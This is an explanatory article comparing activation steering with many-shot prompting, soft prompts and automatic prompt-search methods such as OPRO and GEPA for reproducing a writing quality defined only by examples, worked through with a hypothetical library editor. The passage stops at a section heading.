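# Optimized text prompts and soft prompts for behavior defined by examples

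## Targets given only by examples

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People usually control one with a prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Most prompts describe what their author wants, such as brief answers, formal English, or a source for every figure. This works as long as the author can name the quality, but some qualities are hard to put into words. A person may recognize such a quality at once and agree with others about which answers have it, yet be unable to write a sentence that picks those answers out. They can still provide a set of answers that have it. An example-defined target is a behavior specified by such a set, with no adequate verbal description. Each item in the set, usually an input paired with a wanted output, is called an exemplar.

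Researchers can fit a model's behavior to examples without retraining it, either by optimizing a prompt or by editing the model's internal state while it runs, a method called activation steering. Steering requires white-box access, the ability to read or change a model's internals, but anyone who can send the model text can use a text prompt. Whether an optimized prompt can match steering therefore matters in practice to people without white-box access.

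Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's shared judgment about texts is not captured by explicit criteria. They gathered 317 million preference judgments on 2.8 million texts, from jokes to mathematical answers. They then compared predictors that scored each text against explicit criteria, written as rubrics or small programs, with a language model trained directly on the texts and judgments. For stories on a Reddit writing forum, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The team estimated that the score would level off at 0.668 with further criteria. The trained model reached 0.792, and it remained well ahead after a correction for cues unrelated to quality lowered its score by about 0.05. The team does not claim that the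 remaining gap is tacit knowledge, only that the rival explanations they tested do not account for it. The gap was smaller on a joke forum, where, to their surprise, written criteria accounted for about 85 percent of the predictable preference.

### A running example

Suppose an editor at a library's question service has saved 100 question-and-answer pairs whose answers share a quality. She has tried calling it "patient", "plain" and "unhurried", but each word also fits answers she would reject. She wants a language model's answers to new questions to have this quality too. She can easily get contrasting examples by having the model answer the same 100 questions in its usual way, because those answers lack the quality.

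### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or part of one, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up that number in a table and retrieves a vector, a list of d numbers, which is the token's embedding. In models of the size discussed here d runs to thousands. The embedding, as *Curved Inference* (2025) explains, is also the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer of the network adds its output. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer ℓ as

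h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, while the feed-forward part transforms the vector at a single position. Layers add to the stream rather than replace it, so an early contribution can persist to the end. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares the stream to a communication channel for this reason. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

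The numbers in the lookup table and those used in the layers' arithmetic are weights, which the model learned in training. Prompting and steering both leave the weights frozen. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by whether they change the weights (fine-tuning), the input (prompting) or the activations (steering), which are the intermediate vectors the model computes on the way to an answer. An ordinary prompt can influence the answer only through its token embeddings, whose effect attention carries to later positions.

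### The steering recipe

The standard recipe goes back to Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, and *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) still defines a steering vector in the same way. The editor would run the model on each question followed by its saved answer, and record the residual stream at one chosen layer, for instance at the last token. She would repeat this with each question followed by the model's ordinary answer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

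v = (mean activation with the behavior) − (mean activation without it).

When a new question arrives, she adds a multiple of v to the residual stream at that layer, at every position after the prompt:

h becomes h + αv.

The number α is the steering strength. If the vectors had two numbers instead of thousands, and the means were (2.0, 1.0) with the quality and (1.5, 1.2) without it, v would be (0.5, −0.2). With α = 2, a stream value of (1.0, 1.0) would become (2.0, 0.6). Later layers compute from the altered vector, which shifts the next-token probabilities.

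Because each question appears on both sides of the subtraction, its topic contributes to both means and largely cancels. Averaging over more pairs also reduces the effect of peculiarities in single answers. The procedure takes 200 passes through the model and no training. A negative α pushes answers away from the behavior. Large values damage the answers, and Panickssery and colleagues restricted the range of α after both human readers and a GPT-4 grader found that the text deteriorated.

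No one writes down what the quality is at any point in this procedure. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, applied it to the writing style of individual users, a problem very like the editor's. They contrasted what each user had written with what GPT-3.5 wrote for the same input, then added the resulting vector to Llama 2. On paraphrasing tweets, overlap with the user's real text rose from 0.251 to 0.283 by ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences. On writing abstracts, it rose only from 0.2056 to 0.2060.

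The recipe needs the contrast, and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) describes dependence on contrasting pairs as an inherent limitation of existing steering methods. The vector v contains every systematic difference between the two sets, so its meaning depends on the contrast chosen. It includes shortness if the editor's answers are shorter than the model's, and the difference between human and machine writing if people wrote hers and a machine wrote the others. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, warn that vectors from a user's past writing can retain its subject matter, so that the model imitates topics along with style.

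### Why an instruction starts behind

Published comparisons usually give prompting a written description of the target, which the editor lacks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, started with a written description of each concept and used a language model to generate examples from it. Prompting beat steering on these concepts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reuses the AxBench template for writing the steering prompt, which has a slot for the concept. Nobody can fill that slot adequately in the editor's case, because entering "patient" would just produce patient answers.

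Spangher and colleagues invoke the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which a summary computed from data cannot carry more information about a target than the data did. This doesn't show that words are a poorer medium than vectors, because v is also a summary, which compresses 100 pairs into one list of numbers. The instruction is at a disadvantage because its writer has to know what the examples have in common, while computing v only takes mechanical averaging. An algorithm that derives the prompt from the examples might remove much of that disadvantage.

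### Fitting a prompt to the same pairs

The simplest method is to paste the pairs into the prompt before the new question. This involves no optimization, and with dozens or hundreds of pairs it is called many-shot prompting. It imitated personal style poorly in two studies that used only a handful of texts. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) asked six models to imitate more than 400 ordinary authors from five samples each. For blogs, classifiers accepted GPT-4o's imitations as the author's own work 19 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent with no samples. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten changed little. In Chen and colleagues' tests on a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, five pasted texts raised a GPT-5 judge's score for personalized news headlines from 1.12 to 1.16, while their steering method reached 2.09 with the same number of texts.

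The editor could instead search for text. An algorithm proposes candidate prompts, scores each by how probable it makes the saved answers (or by how good the resulting answers are), and keeps the best. Another language model can write the candidates after reading the example pairs, or the algorithm can swap individual tokens using gradients, which show how a small change in each input number would affect the result. Both methods produce a hard prompt, which is made of ordinary vocabulary tokens but may not be readable to a person.

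It is also possible to give up tokens altogether. The layers accept any list of d numbers, whether or not it appears in the embedding table. A soft prompt is a sequence of such vectors, fed to the model in the place of token embeddings. Training adjusts them, with the weights frozen, to minimize

loss = − Σ log p(saved answer | soft prompt, question),

which means making the saved answers as probable as possible across all pairs. Prefix tuning goes further into the model and learns extra vectors, called keys and values, at every attention layer. A learned word, or neologism, is at the modest end: a soft prompt of one new token, used inside an ordinary sentence.

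Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for Google's Gemma 3 4B on data structured much like the editor's. Each training item contained a question ending in a request for the new kind of answer, a response that showed the concept, and a response typical of the model's default behavior. One of their concepts comes close to a target defined by examples: answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. A program can check this criterion, but it is hard to turn into writing advice. Gemma's answers met it 28 percent of the time with five examples in the prompt and 67 percent of the time with the learned word. The word was trained on far more than five examples, so the difference reflects the amount of data as well as the method.

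### Three meanings of closing the gap

A claim that a prompt matches steering may be about behavior, internal states or control. A prompt can match steering on one of these without matching it on the others.

Most users care most about equal behavior on new inputs. This means that answers to questions outside the 100 show the quality as often and as strongly under the prompt as under steering. The questions have to be new because a prompt with many adjustable numbers can fit the saved answers without capturing what they share.

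Requiring equal internal states is far stricter than requiring equal behavior, because the residual stream under the prompt must match the steered one. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove under stated assumptions that text prompts almost surely never achieve an exact match. Steering usually adds the same vector αv at every position, whereas Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found in *Steer Like the LLM* that a prompt shifts the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Different internal states can still lead to the same answer, so a mismatch does not rule out equal behavior.

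Equal control concerns strength and side effects. With steering, the editor can adjust the strength by raising or lowering a number, even below zero. A fixed prompt has no such setting, and she cannot write "slightly more of it" when she has no word for "it", though a learned word might give her one. Side effects are changes to anything else, such as fluency, relevance or unrelated skills. Ostermann and colleagues call the absence of side effects specificity. Wu and colleagues included some of these side effects in their scoring. A judge gave each answer 0 to 2 points each for the concept, relevance to the question and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one made it zero.

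### The share of the gap closed

For behavior, a single fraction makes methods comparable:

share of the gap closed = (method's score − unprompted score) / (exemplars' score − unprompted score).

The exemplars' score is the grade of the saved answers, which may be much higher than the model's score with those answers pasted into its prompt. Suppose the editor grades answers from 0 to 10. The unprompted model averages 2.0, her saved answers average 8.0, and the model with a soft prompt averages 6.5 on new questions. The soft prompt's share of the gap is (6.5 − 2.0) / (8.0 − 2.0) = 4.5 / 6.0, or 75 percent. She would compare this with the steering vector's share on the same questions.

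Hewitt and colleagues report their results in this form. Their learned word for long answers closed 36 percent of the gap, and the one for short answers closed 105 percent. A figure above 100 percent means the answers overshot the target, not that they matched it better. The exemplars of short answers averaged 90 words, and 105 percent implies an average of roughly 55. The fraction also becomes unstable when its denominator is small. If the saved answers had averaged only 2.5 against the model's 2.0, a grading error of a quarter of a point would move the share by 50 percentage points.

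Grading is awkward when the target is defined only by examples, because the usual automatic judge, a language model, needs a description of what to look for. The editor can grade the answers herself without knowing which method produced them, which is slow but faithful to the target. Or she can train a classifier to tell her saved answers from ordinary ones, much as Wang and colleagues trained verification classifiers to recognize authors, which were right on 88 to 91 percent of human-written texts. But a classifier trained on the same two sets as v can pick up the same irrelevant differences, such as length, and would then give steering higher grades for reproducing them.

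## Putting the examples in the prompt

If the editor pastes all 100 pairs above each new question, she needs no training run or white-box access, and the model receives everything that a fitted prompt could have learned from. This many-shot prompting is therefore the baseline that an optimized prompt has to beat. In the earlier grading example, the soft prompt's average of 6.5 closed 75 percent of the gap. If the model averaged 7.0 with the pairs in its prompt, pasting would close 83 percent, and the only reason to train the soft prompt would be to reduce the compute per call. Hewitt and colleagues' learned word beat a prompt with five examples, which is a much weaker baseline than a prompt with 100.

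### Inference without training

Because the weights stay frozen, any adaptation to the examples has to happen in the activations. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain why training produces this ability. Training text comes from many sources with different regularities, and nothing tells the model which source it is reading. To predict the next token well, it has to infer the source from the text so far. The best possible predictor does this by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

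p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | source, text) × p(source | text),

where the sum runs over all sources. An example that fits one source better than the others raises that source's weight in the sum.

Genewein and colleagues study small networks trained on sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with its own random bias. After k heads in n flips, the ideal predictor gives the next flip a (k + 1)/(n + 2) probability of heads, so eight heads in ten flips yield 9/12, or 0.75. Networks can learn to approximate this rule and then adapt to a new coin with no change in their weights. In the editor's case, kinds of writer correspond to the coins. Her pairs make one kind more probable, and the model continues as that writer would, without needing a word for the quality.

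The theory also implies that examples can't produce a target behavior that differs substantially from everything in the training text, because that behavior has no weight for them to raise. Examples may also fail to produce a target that mixes several behaviors. No sequence of flips makes the ideal predictor expect a coin that lands heads either 20 percent or 80 percent of the time, because a long balanced sequence makes it expect half heads. Similarly, if two librarians with different manners wrote the editor's 100 answers, the model might produce a blend that neither would write.

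Real language models only partly resemble the ideal predictor, and some copy where they should infer. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests which of the two a model does. A prompt defines word endings, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many, and shows some combinations on invented words. It then asks for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the closest example, "zud-or-um", gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one and three fell between. Size did not determine the result, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rule.

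*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) reports that when a few examples broke the pattern of the rest, language models changed their answers most for inputs close to those examples and less for inputs further away. If the same is true of style, the editor's pairs will have the most effect on new questions that resemble the ones in the pairs.

### The belief model

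Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put exemplars and steering into a single formula. They treat the model as dividing its belief between a target concept c and everything else. The odds of c are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and the formula gives their natural logarithm:

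log odds of c = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

p(behavior) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of exemplars.
- m is the steering strength. The steering recipe above called it α, a letter with another meaning here.
- a is the change in log odds per unit of steering strength.
- b is the log odds with no exemplars and no steering, so it measures the model's prior inclination to the behavior.
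- γ sets how much evidence the exemplars carry.
- α discounts that evidence as exemplars accumulate. At α = 0 each exemplar would add the same amount, while at α = 0.5 a hundred exemplars count only ten times as much as one.

The sum comes from Bayes' rule, which adds the evidence to the prior odds when both are expressed as logarithms. Every exemplar in the experiments fits c, so the evidence grows with N. The discount reflects earlier findings that this growth is less than proportional to N. For steering, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. Adding m times that direction then shifts the log odds by the same amount for any text, which is equivalent to changing the prior odds.

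Suppose a = 2, b = −4, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5. With 25 exemplars and no steering, the log odds are −4 + 0.8 × 5 = 0, so the behavior has a probability of one half.

| Exemplars | Probability, no steering | Probability, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The probability follows a sigmoid in N^(1−α), rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off. Steering shifts this curve, so that with m = 1 the behavior becomes more likely than not after about six exemplars instead of 25. In this model, adding enough exemplars can always produce the same effect as a steering vector.

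Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They mainly targeted five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement, and the exemplars were questions of this kind, answered as the persona would. The team tried 33 steering strengths from −10 to +10 and 25 exemplar counts from 0 to 128, and averaged the results over 100 random sets of exemplars. They fitted the four constants separately for each model and persona, each time leaving out a few neighboring strengths and predicting the results at those strengths. Predicted and observed probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average for the smaller Llama, and at 0.97 or 0.98 for the other three models.

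These correlations cover a narrow set of cases. The held-out data contained new steering strengths but the same personas and exemplar counts, so the fit does not show that the formula can forecast a new behavior. Steering also shifted the log odds steadily only within a limited range of strengths, between −3 and +3 for some personas in the smaller Llama and half that for others. Stronger steering pushed the answers toward chance, even with many exemplars in the prompt. Every target was a choice among a few fixed answers, whereas the editor wants whole paragraphs. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's ratings of a story's emotions sentence by sentence and found belief harder to model on free-form text, because the evidence varies enormously from one passage to another.

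A steering vector that gives the same answers as real examples may also stop matching them as the model reads more evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, showed models records of coin flips. They then added a steering vector once, at the last few positions, to imitate a record with a different share of heads. After sixteen new flips, at most 12 percent of the edit's effect remained in one 8-billion-parameter model and 24 percent in another, compared with 42 and 43 percent for the effect of real records. A neutral passage of the same length left the edit intact. A third model, Qwen3.8-27B, kept the edit about as well as a real record. The editor would instead follow a recipe that adds its vector at every position after the prompt. An edit kept in place this way acts as a constant offset, as the belief model assumes.

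### When more examples stop helping

In 2024, as context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) grew, researchers began to fill prompts with thousands of examples. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) recounts that they sometimes included an entire dataset. Some of these prompts performed as well as fine-tuning, but later results depend much more on the task and the model.

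Chung, Liu and colleagues confirmed in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) that adding exemplars steadily improves classification. When the exemplars contained worked reasoning, however, adding more of them often lowered the accuracy of ordinary models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Models trained to reason before answering did benefit. For example, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry problems rose from 66 to 73 percent as the number of exemplars increased from 16 to 128. Strong models can also gain little from more exemplars. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better on academic questions with 250 to 400 exemplars than with eight, and sometimes did worse because it made more formatting errors. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), GPT-5-mini gained 4.7 percent between 8 and 512 exemplars, while o3-mini gained 1.8 percent and declined after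 64.

The editor's task is open-ended writing, and the evidence conflicts on whether adding more examples helps with such tasks. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) found that performance on open-ended tasks usually kept improving from 4 to 128 randomly chosen examples, probably because longer answers carry more information. But in *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026), which asked models to imitate individual authors, performance peaked at five excerpts out of a possible 20.

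Under the belief model, the small change that Wang and colleagues saw between two and ten samples has two possible explanations. Ten samples may have been too few, since the sigmoid is flat at its start, or the language models may have reached a ceiling well short of the target. Neither explains a peak followed by a decline, because in the formula consistent exemplars can only help. The decline must then have a cause outside the belief model, such as distraction by a long prompt.

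The editor can find the point where adding examples starts to help less by setting aside 20 pairs and grading the answers to them with 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 of the other pairs in the prompt. She should repeat each count with several random draws. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025) found that most of the average improvement came within the first eight examples, but individual sequences of examples didn't consistently level off there, and a prompt with one badly chosen example could do worse than a prompt with none.

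### Choosing and ordering the exemplars

The editor may not need all 100 examples if a few produce most of the gain. *From Few to Many* (2025) argues that the gains from many-shot prompting can come from a small, high-performing subset of the examples. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested small open models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. A few representative examples worked as well as larger sets or better.

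A common method is to choose the saved examples most similar to each new question. In Chung and colleagues' tests, this helped models classify banking queries but made them worse at mathematics, where problems that look alike may need different methods. *Exploring the Role of Diversity in Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2025) warns of topical bias, because examples that resemble the question also resemble each other. Choosing varied examples avoids that redundancy, and *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the advantage of variety lasted as the number of examples grew.

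Choosing examples similar to the new text can make a model worse at matching a writer's style. When Wang and colleagues replaced random writing samples with samples on the same topic as the new text, the rate at which a classifier placed the true author among its top five guesses fell from 69 to 36 percent for emails and from 44 to 22 percent for blogs. They attribute the drop to the narrower samples showing too little of the writer's range. The classifier also relies on topic, so the figures may not measure style alone. Still, the results support giving the model saved answers on varied subjects.

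The order of exemplars matters nearly as much as the choice of exemplars. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested ten sets of exemplars in ten orders each. Accuracy varied with an average standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points between sets and 2.0 between orders of the same set. On mathematics problems, where the model writes out its answer, choice mattered 46 percent more than order. Trying 64 to 100 orders on a separate set of graded questions was enough to find a good one, but the result leveled off only at about 250 questions, more than the editor has. A good order for one dataset was no better than average on another. Adding exemplars may not remove the problem, since Chung and colleagues found that it made order matter less in classification but more with worked reasoning. Both teams marked answers right or wrong, so their results don't show how much order affects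 a manner of writing.

Layout also matters. In Li, Wu and colleagues' coin experiments, sixteen new flips changed a model's predictions when they were on a separate line under a heading, but had almost no effect when they were added to the end of the existing line. The editor should therefore mark clearly where each pair begins and ends.

### Copying the content along with the quality

Each saved answer has a subject, facts and phrasing as well as the quality it exemplifies. The steering recipe removes much of that extra content by subtracting ordinary answers to the same questions. A prompt full of exemplars has no such subtraction, so the model has to infer which features to reproduce.

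A model can pick up the wrong features from examples in a prompt. In *Automatic Generation of Highlights for Academic Paper Via Prompt-based Learning* (2026), ChatGPT wrote summary points for research papers, and more examples generally improved them. On one of three datasets, however, a single example worked best. The suggested reason is that the examples there differed in content from the test papers, and adding more pulled the output toward their own subject matter. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) offers indirect evidence that even a single word can influence the output. A secret word in the prompt left detectable traces in long pieces of writing, but not in short jokes. In every model, the traces were stronger when the word was in the user's message than in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

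The prompt in *Weightless Fine-Tuning* forbids quoting the excerpts, which addresses repeated sentences but not borrowed subjects. The editor could also put her pairs in the system prompt and search new answers for distinctive phrases from the old ones. She should count copied content as a failure when she grades. Otherwise, a prompt that leads the model to repeat her saved answers may appear to match their quality.

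### The cost of 30,000 tokens

At 300 tokens per pair, 100 examples add 30,000 tokens to each call. Over a thousand questions, that adds up to 30 million tokens, and if each question takes 50 tokens, the examples make up 99.8 percent of the input. Showing the examples once and then removing them would not work well. When Li, Wu and colleagues hid the first 48 of 64 coin flips from all later positions, the record of flips had only about a third of its usual effect on Llama 3.1 8B's predictions. The models seem to use the evidence directly for each prediction instead of relying on a stored summary of it.

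Caching saves much of the repeated work. For every token, each attention layer computes a key and a value, which are vectors that later positions attend to. These depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if every call begins with the same 30,000 tokens, the server can store their keys and values and reuse them. The model then processes only the new question and its own answer.

Even with caching, each new token still attends to all 30,000 stored positions, and the examples take up their full length in the context window. A soft prompt of 20 vectors would take up only 20 positions. Llama 3.1 8B stores 2,048 numbers per token at each of its 32 layers, so at two bytes per number the editor's examples need about 3.9 gigabytes of memory. The server must also recompute everything after the first token that changes, so selecting or reordering examples for each question gives up most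 of the benefit.

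## Searching for a written instruction with a language model

Pasting the editor's 100 pairs into the prompt adds 30,000 tokens to every call. A language model could instead read the pairs once and write an instruction of perhaps 50 tokens that describes what they share. Its first attempt is unlikely to be its best, so researchers have it write many instructions and test each one on the model they want to control. The search doesn't require white-box access, and the editor can read the resulting instruction.

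### The loop and its variants

Most of these methods repeat four steps:

1. A language model reads some exemplars and proposes several instructions.
2. The target model answers a set of questions under each instruction, and a program scores the answers.
3. A language model reads the low-scoring answers and describes in words what went wrong.
4. It rewrites the best instructions to correct those faults, and the new versions return to step 2.

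An early method, APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), skips the criticism in step 3. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, showed a model five input-output pairs and had it guess the instruction behind them. APE scored the guesses on a few examples, dropped the weak ones and tested the rest on more examples. On 24 simple tasks, such as naming a word's second letter, the instructions it selected did at least as well as human-written ones. Writing variations on the best candidates improved the candidates overall but seldom produced a better final instruction.

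ProTeGi, a method from *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023), added written criticism to the search. It ran the current prompt on 64 examples and sorted the errors into groups of four. For each group, a model wrote four descriptions of the prompt's flaws. Pryzant and colleagues called these descriptions "gradients", after the quantities a training algorithm uses to change a network's weights. The model then edited the prompt once for each description and paraphrased each edited prompt twice. ProTeGi used beam search, which keeps several candidates each round, and carried four prompts into the next round. It chose them with a bandit algorithm, which reduces testing by using most of the test questions on candidates that still look promising.

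In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced the criticism with a record of results. Their method, OPRO, gives a model its past instructions and their scores, ordered from worst to best, along with a few exemplars, and prompts it for a better instruction. On school mathematics with Google's PaLM 2-L, OPRO found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which gave 80.2 percent accuracy. The older "Let's think step by step" gave 71.8 percent, and a longer sentence with nearly the same meaning gave 58.8 percent, so an instruction with the right meaning can score badly because of its wording.

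*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) describes MIPRO, which searches for instructions and exemplars together. MIPRO, the basis of the widely used MIPROv2, runs training questions through the model and keeps high-scoring answers as exemplars. A language model writes a batch of instructions from a summary of the data, and a statistical model predicts which combinations of instructions and exemplars are worth testing next. The search adds no new instructions after the first batch, so a poor batch limits what it can find.

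*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) returned to written criticism but changed how it selects candidates. Its grader returns a score and text, such as an error message or a list of failed criteria, and a language model uses the text to rewrite the instruction. GEPA keeps the candidates that do best on at least one validation question, and drops any that another candidate matches or beats on every question. It then picks one at random to rewrite, favoring those that do best on more questions. For the editor, an instruction that works only for questions about local history could survive despite a low average, and a later rewrite might build on it. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this selection rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the top candidate and 5.1 for a beam search of width four.

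| Method | Proposal | Feedback | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE | Guesses from exemplars | Scores | Filtering on growing sets of examples |
| ProTeGi | Edits and paraphrases | Written criticism of errors | Beam search with a bandit algorithm |
| OPRO | New instructions based on a record of old ones | Scores | Highest score |
| MIPROv2 | Instructions from a data summary, plus the model's own good answers | Scores | Statistical model of combinations |
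| GEPA | Rewrites of a sampled candidate | Written criticism, including the grader's text | Leaders on individual questions |

Across six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA averaged 65.2, MIPROv2 58.7 and the unoptimized prompt 53.0.

### When no answer is correct

Researchers tested these methods mainly on tasks with correct answers. ProTeGi, for example, treats any answer that differs from the label as an error. But a new answer can differ from the editor's saved answer in every sentence and still have the quality she wants, so she needs a score that measures closeness to the whole set of saved answers. A language model can write the criticism by comparing the new answer with the saved one and describing what the new one lacks.

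*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) showed that a search can work without correct answers. A judge model compares the outputs of two prompts without access to the prompts themselves, picks the better set and explains why. Another model then uses the explanation to rewrite the losing prompt. On six of nine reasoning tasks, this method did about as well without correct answers as with them. On a task about ambiguous sentences, however, extra training questions didn't help unless the judge had the answers, probably because it couldn't identify the better outputs without them. A judge that can't detect the editor's quality would fail in the same way.

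Comparing every pair of candidates soon takes a lot of computation, since 20 instructions make 190 pairs. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) therefore treats the search as a dueling bandit problem, in which an algorithm chooses which pairs to compare.

PrefPO's judge also works from written criteria, which the editor doesn't have. She would have to show it saved answers instead.

### Three scores and how to game them

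A search keeps whatever raises the score, including anything that raises it without producing the quality. The editor has three obvious choices of score.

A candidate instruction can be scored by the likelihood of the saved answers given that instruction, which soft-prompt training also maximizes. Zhou and colleagues tried this score because it can distinguish between poor candidates that get no answers right. Pryzant and colleagues found in preliminary tests that it did not help ProTeGi. Computing the score requires a service that reports the probability of a given text.

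The easiest way to game the score is to paste text from the example answers into the instruction. Suppose a good instruction makes each token of a 300-token answer 5 percent more probable. The log probability of the answer rises by 300 × ln 1.05, or about 15. An instruction that quotes a 40-token sentence from the same answer might raise the probability of each quoted token from 0.1 to 0.9, a gain of 40 × ln 9, or about 88. The search would select the instruction with the quotation because its gain is about six times as large.

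Scoring on pairs that the proposing model has never read removes most of this advantage, though not the benefit of quoting a stock phrase that runs through all the saved answers. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, faced a more acute version of the problem, because in their system a language model writes each prompt with the reference answer in view. They measure copying by comparing short sequences of characters:

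copying = (sequences in both prompt and answer but not in the question) / (sequences in the answer but not in the question).

Their system rejects any prompt that scores above a set limit on this measure. A prompt that paraphrases the answer still scores low, so they also tell the writing model not to rephrase the answer, and they reject prompts with phrases that announce an answer.

A classifier trained to separate the editor's saved answers from ordinary ones is more tolerant, because it can accept an answer that shares no wording with the saved one. But the search will also favor instructions that reproduce any irrelevant difference the classifier has learned. If the saved answers are shorter than the ordinary ones, the instruction "Answer in under 80 words" could score highest.

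A measure trained on other texts depends less on chance features of the 100 pairs. Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, scored an instruction by the distance between the resulting text and the target text, using a model trained to place texts by the same author close together. They then repeated the grading with two other style models that had not been used to produce the instructions. The editor could likewise search with one measure and check the best instruction with another.

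A judge model can read several saved answers and choose which of two new answers belongs with them. It may detect features that a classifier trained on 200 texts would miss. It may also choose an answer because of an irrelevant similarity, such as mentioning the reading room, as many saved answers do. Instructions that add such details to the answers would then score well.

Even explicit criteria do not prevent gaming. Singhal and colleagues ran searches on instructions with checkable requirements. TextGrad, a software package that extends textual gradients, changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65" and banned words that the original instruction allowed. A language model flagged such tricks in 86 percent of TextGrad's prompts and 37 percent of PrefPO's. It also flagged 13 percent of the original, unoptimized prompts, so the difference between the methods is more reliable than either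 figure.

### Two rounds for the library editor

Suppose the editor uses 60 pairs for proposals and criticism, 20 for scoring and 20 for a final test. A judge reads five saved answers from the first group. For each scoring question, it then chooses between the answer written under a candidate instruction and the model's ordinary answer. The scores in this example are invented.

| Round | Instruction | Wins out of 20 |
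|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Be patient and plain." | 11 |
| 1 | "Start from what the reader already knows and add one new point at a time." | 14 |
| 1 | An instruction that quotes four sentences from saved answers | 17 |
| 2 | "Judge from the question what the reader already knows. Start there and add one new point at a time." | 16 |
| 2 | "Begin on familiar ground and introduce new points singly." | 12 |
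| 2 | The 14-win instruction plus "End by suggesting where to look next." | 13 |

The copying limit removes the instruction with 17 wins, which leaves the one with 14. A language model compares that instruction's six losing answers with the saved answers to the same questions and reports that the losing answers explained basics the reader's question had already covered. Correcting this fault produces the instruction with 16 wins. The paraphrase drops to 12 wins with no real change in meaning, as expected from OPRO's results.

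The gain from 14 to 16 may be luck. With 20 questions and a true win rate of 70 percent, the number of wins has a standard deviation of about two. The more candidates she tries, the more likely it is that a lucky one ranks first. *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by drawing 20 random resamples of the validation questions and choosing the candidate that wins the most resamples. In the paper's tests, generating more varied candidates without this precaution lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

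The editor then grades answers to the 20 untouched questions. If the answers average 5.0 on her scale, the instruction closes 50 percent of the gap, compared with the 83 percent that pasting the pairs closed in the earlier example.

### Do the criticisms work like gradients?

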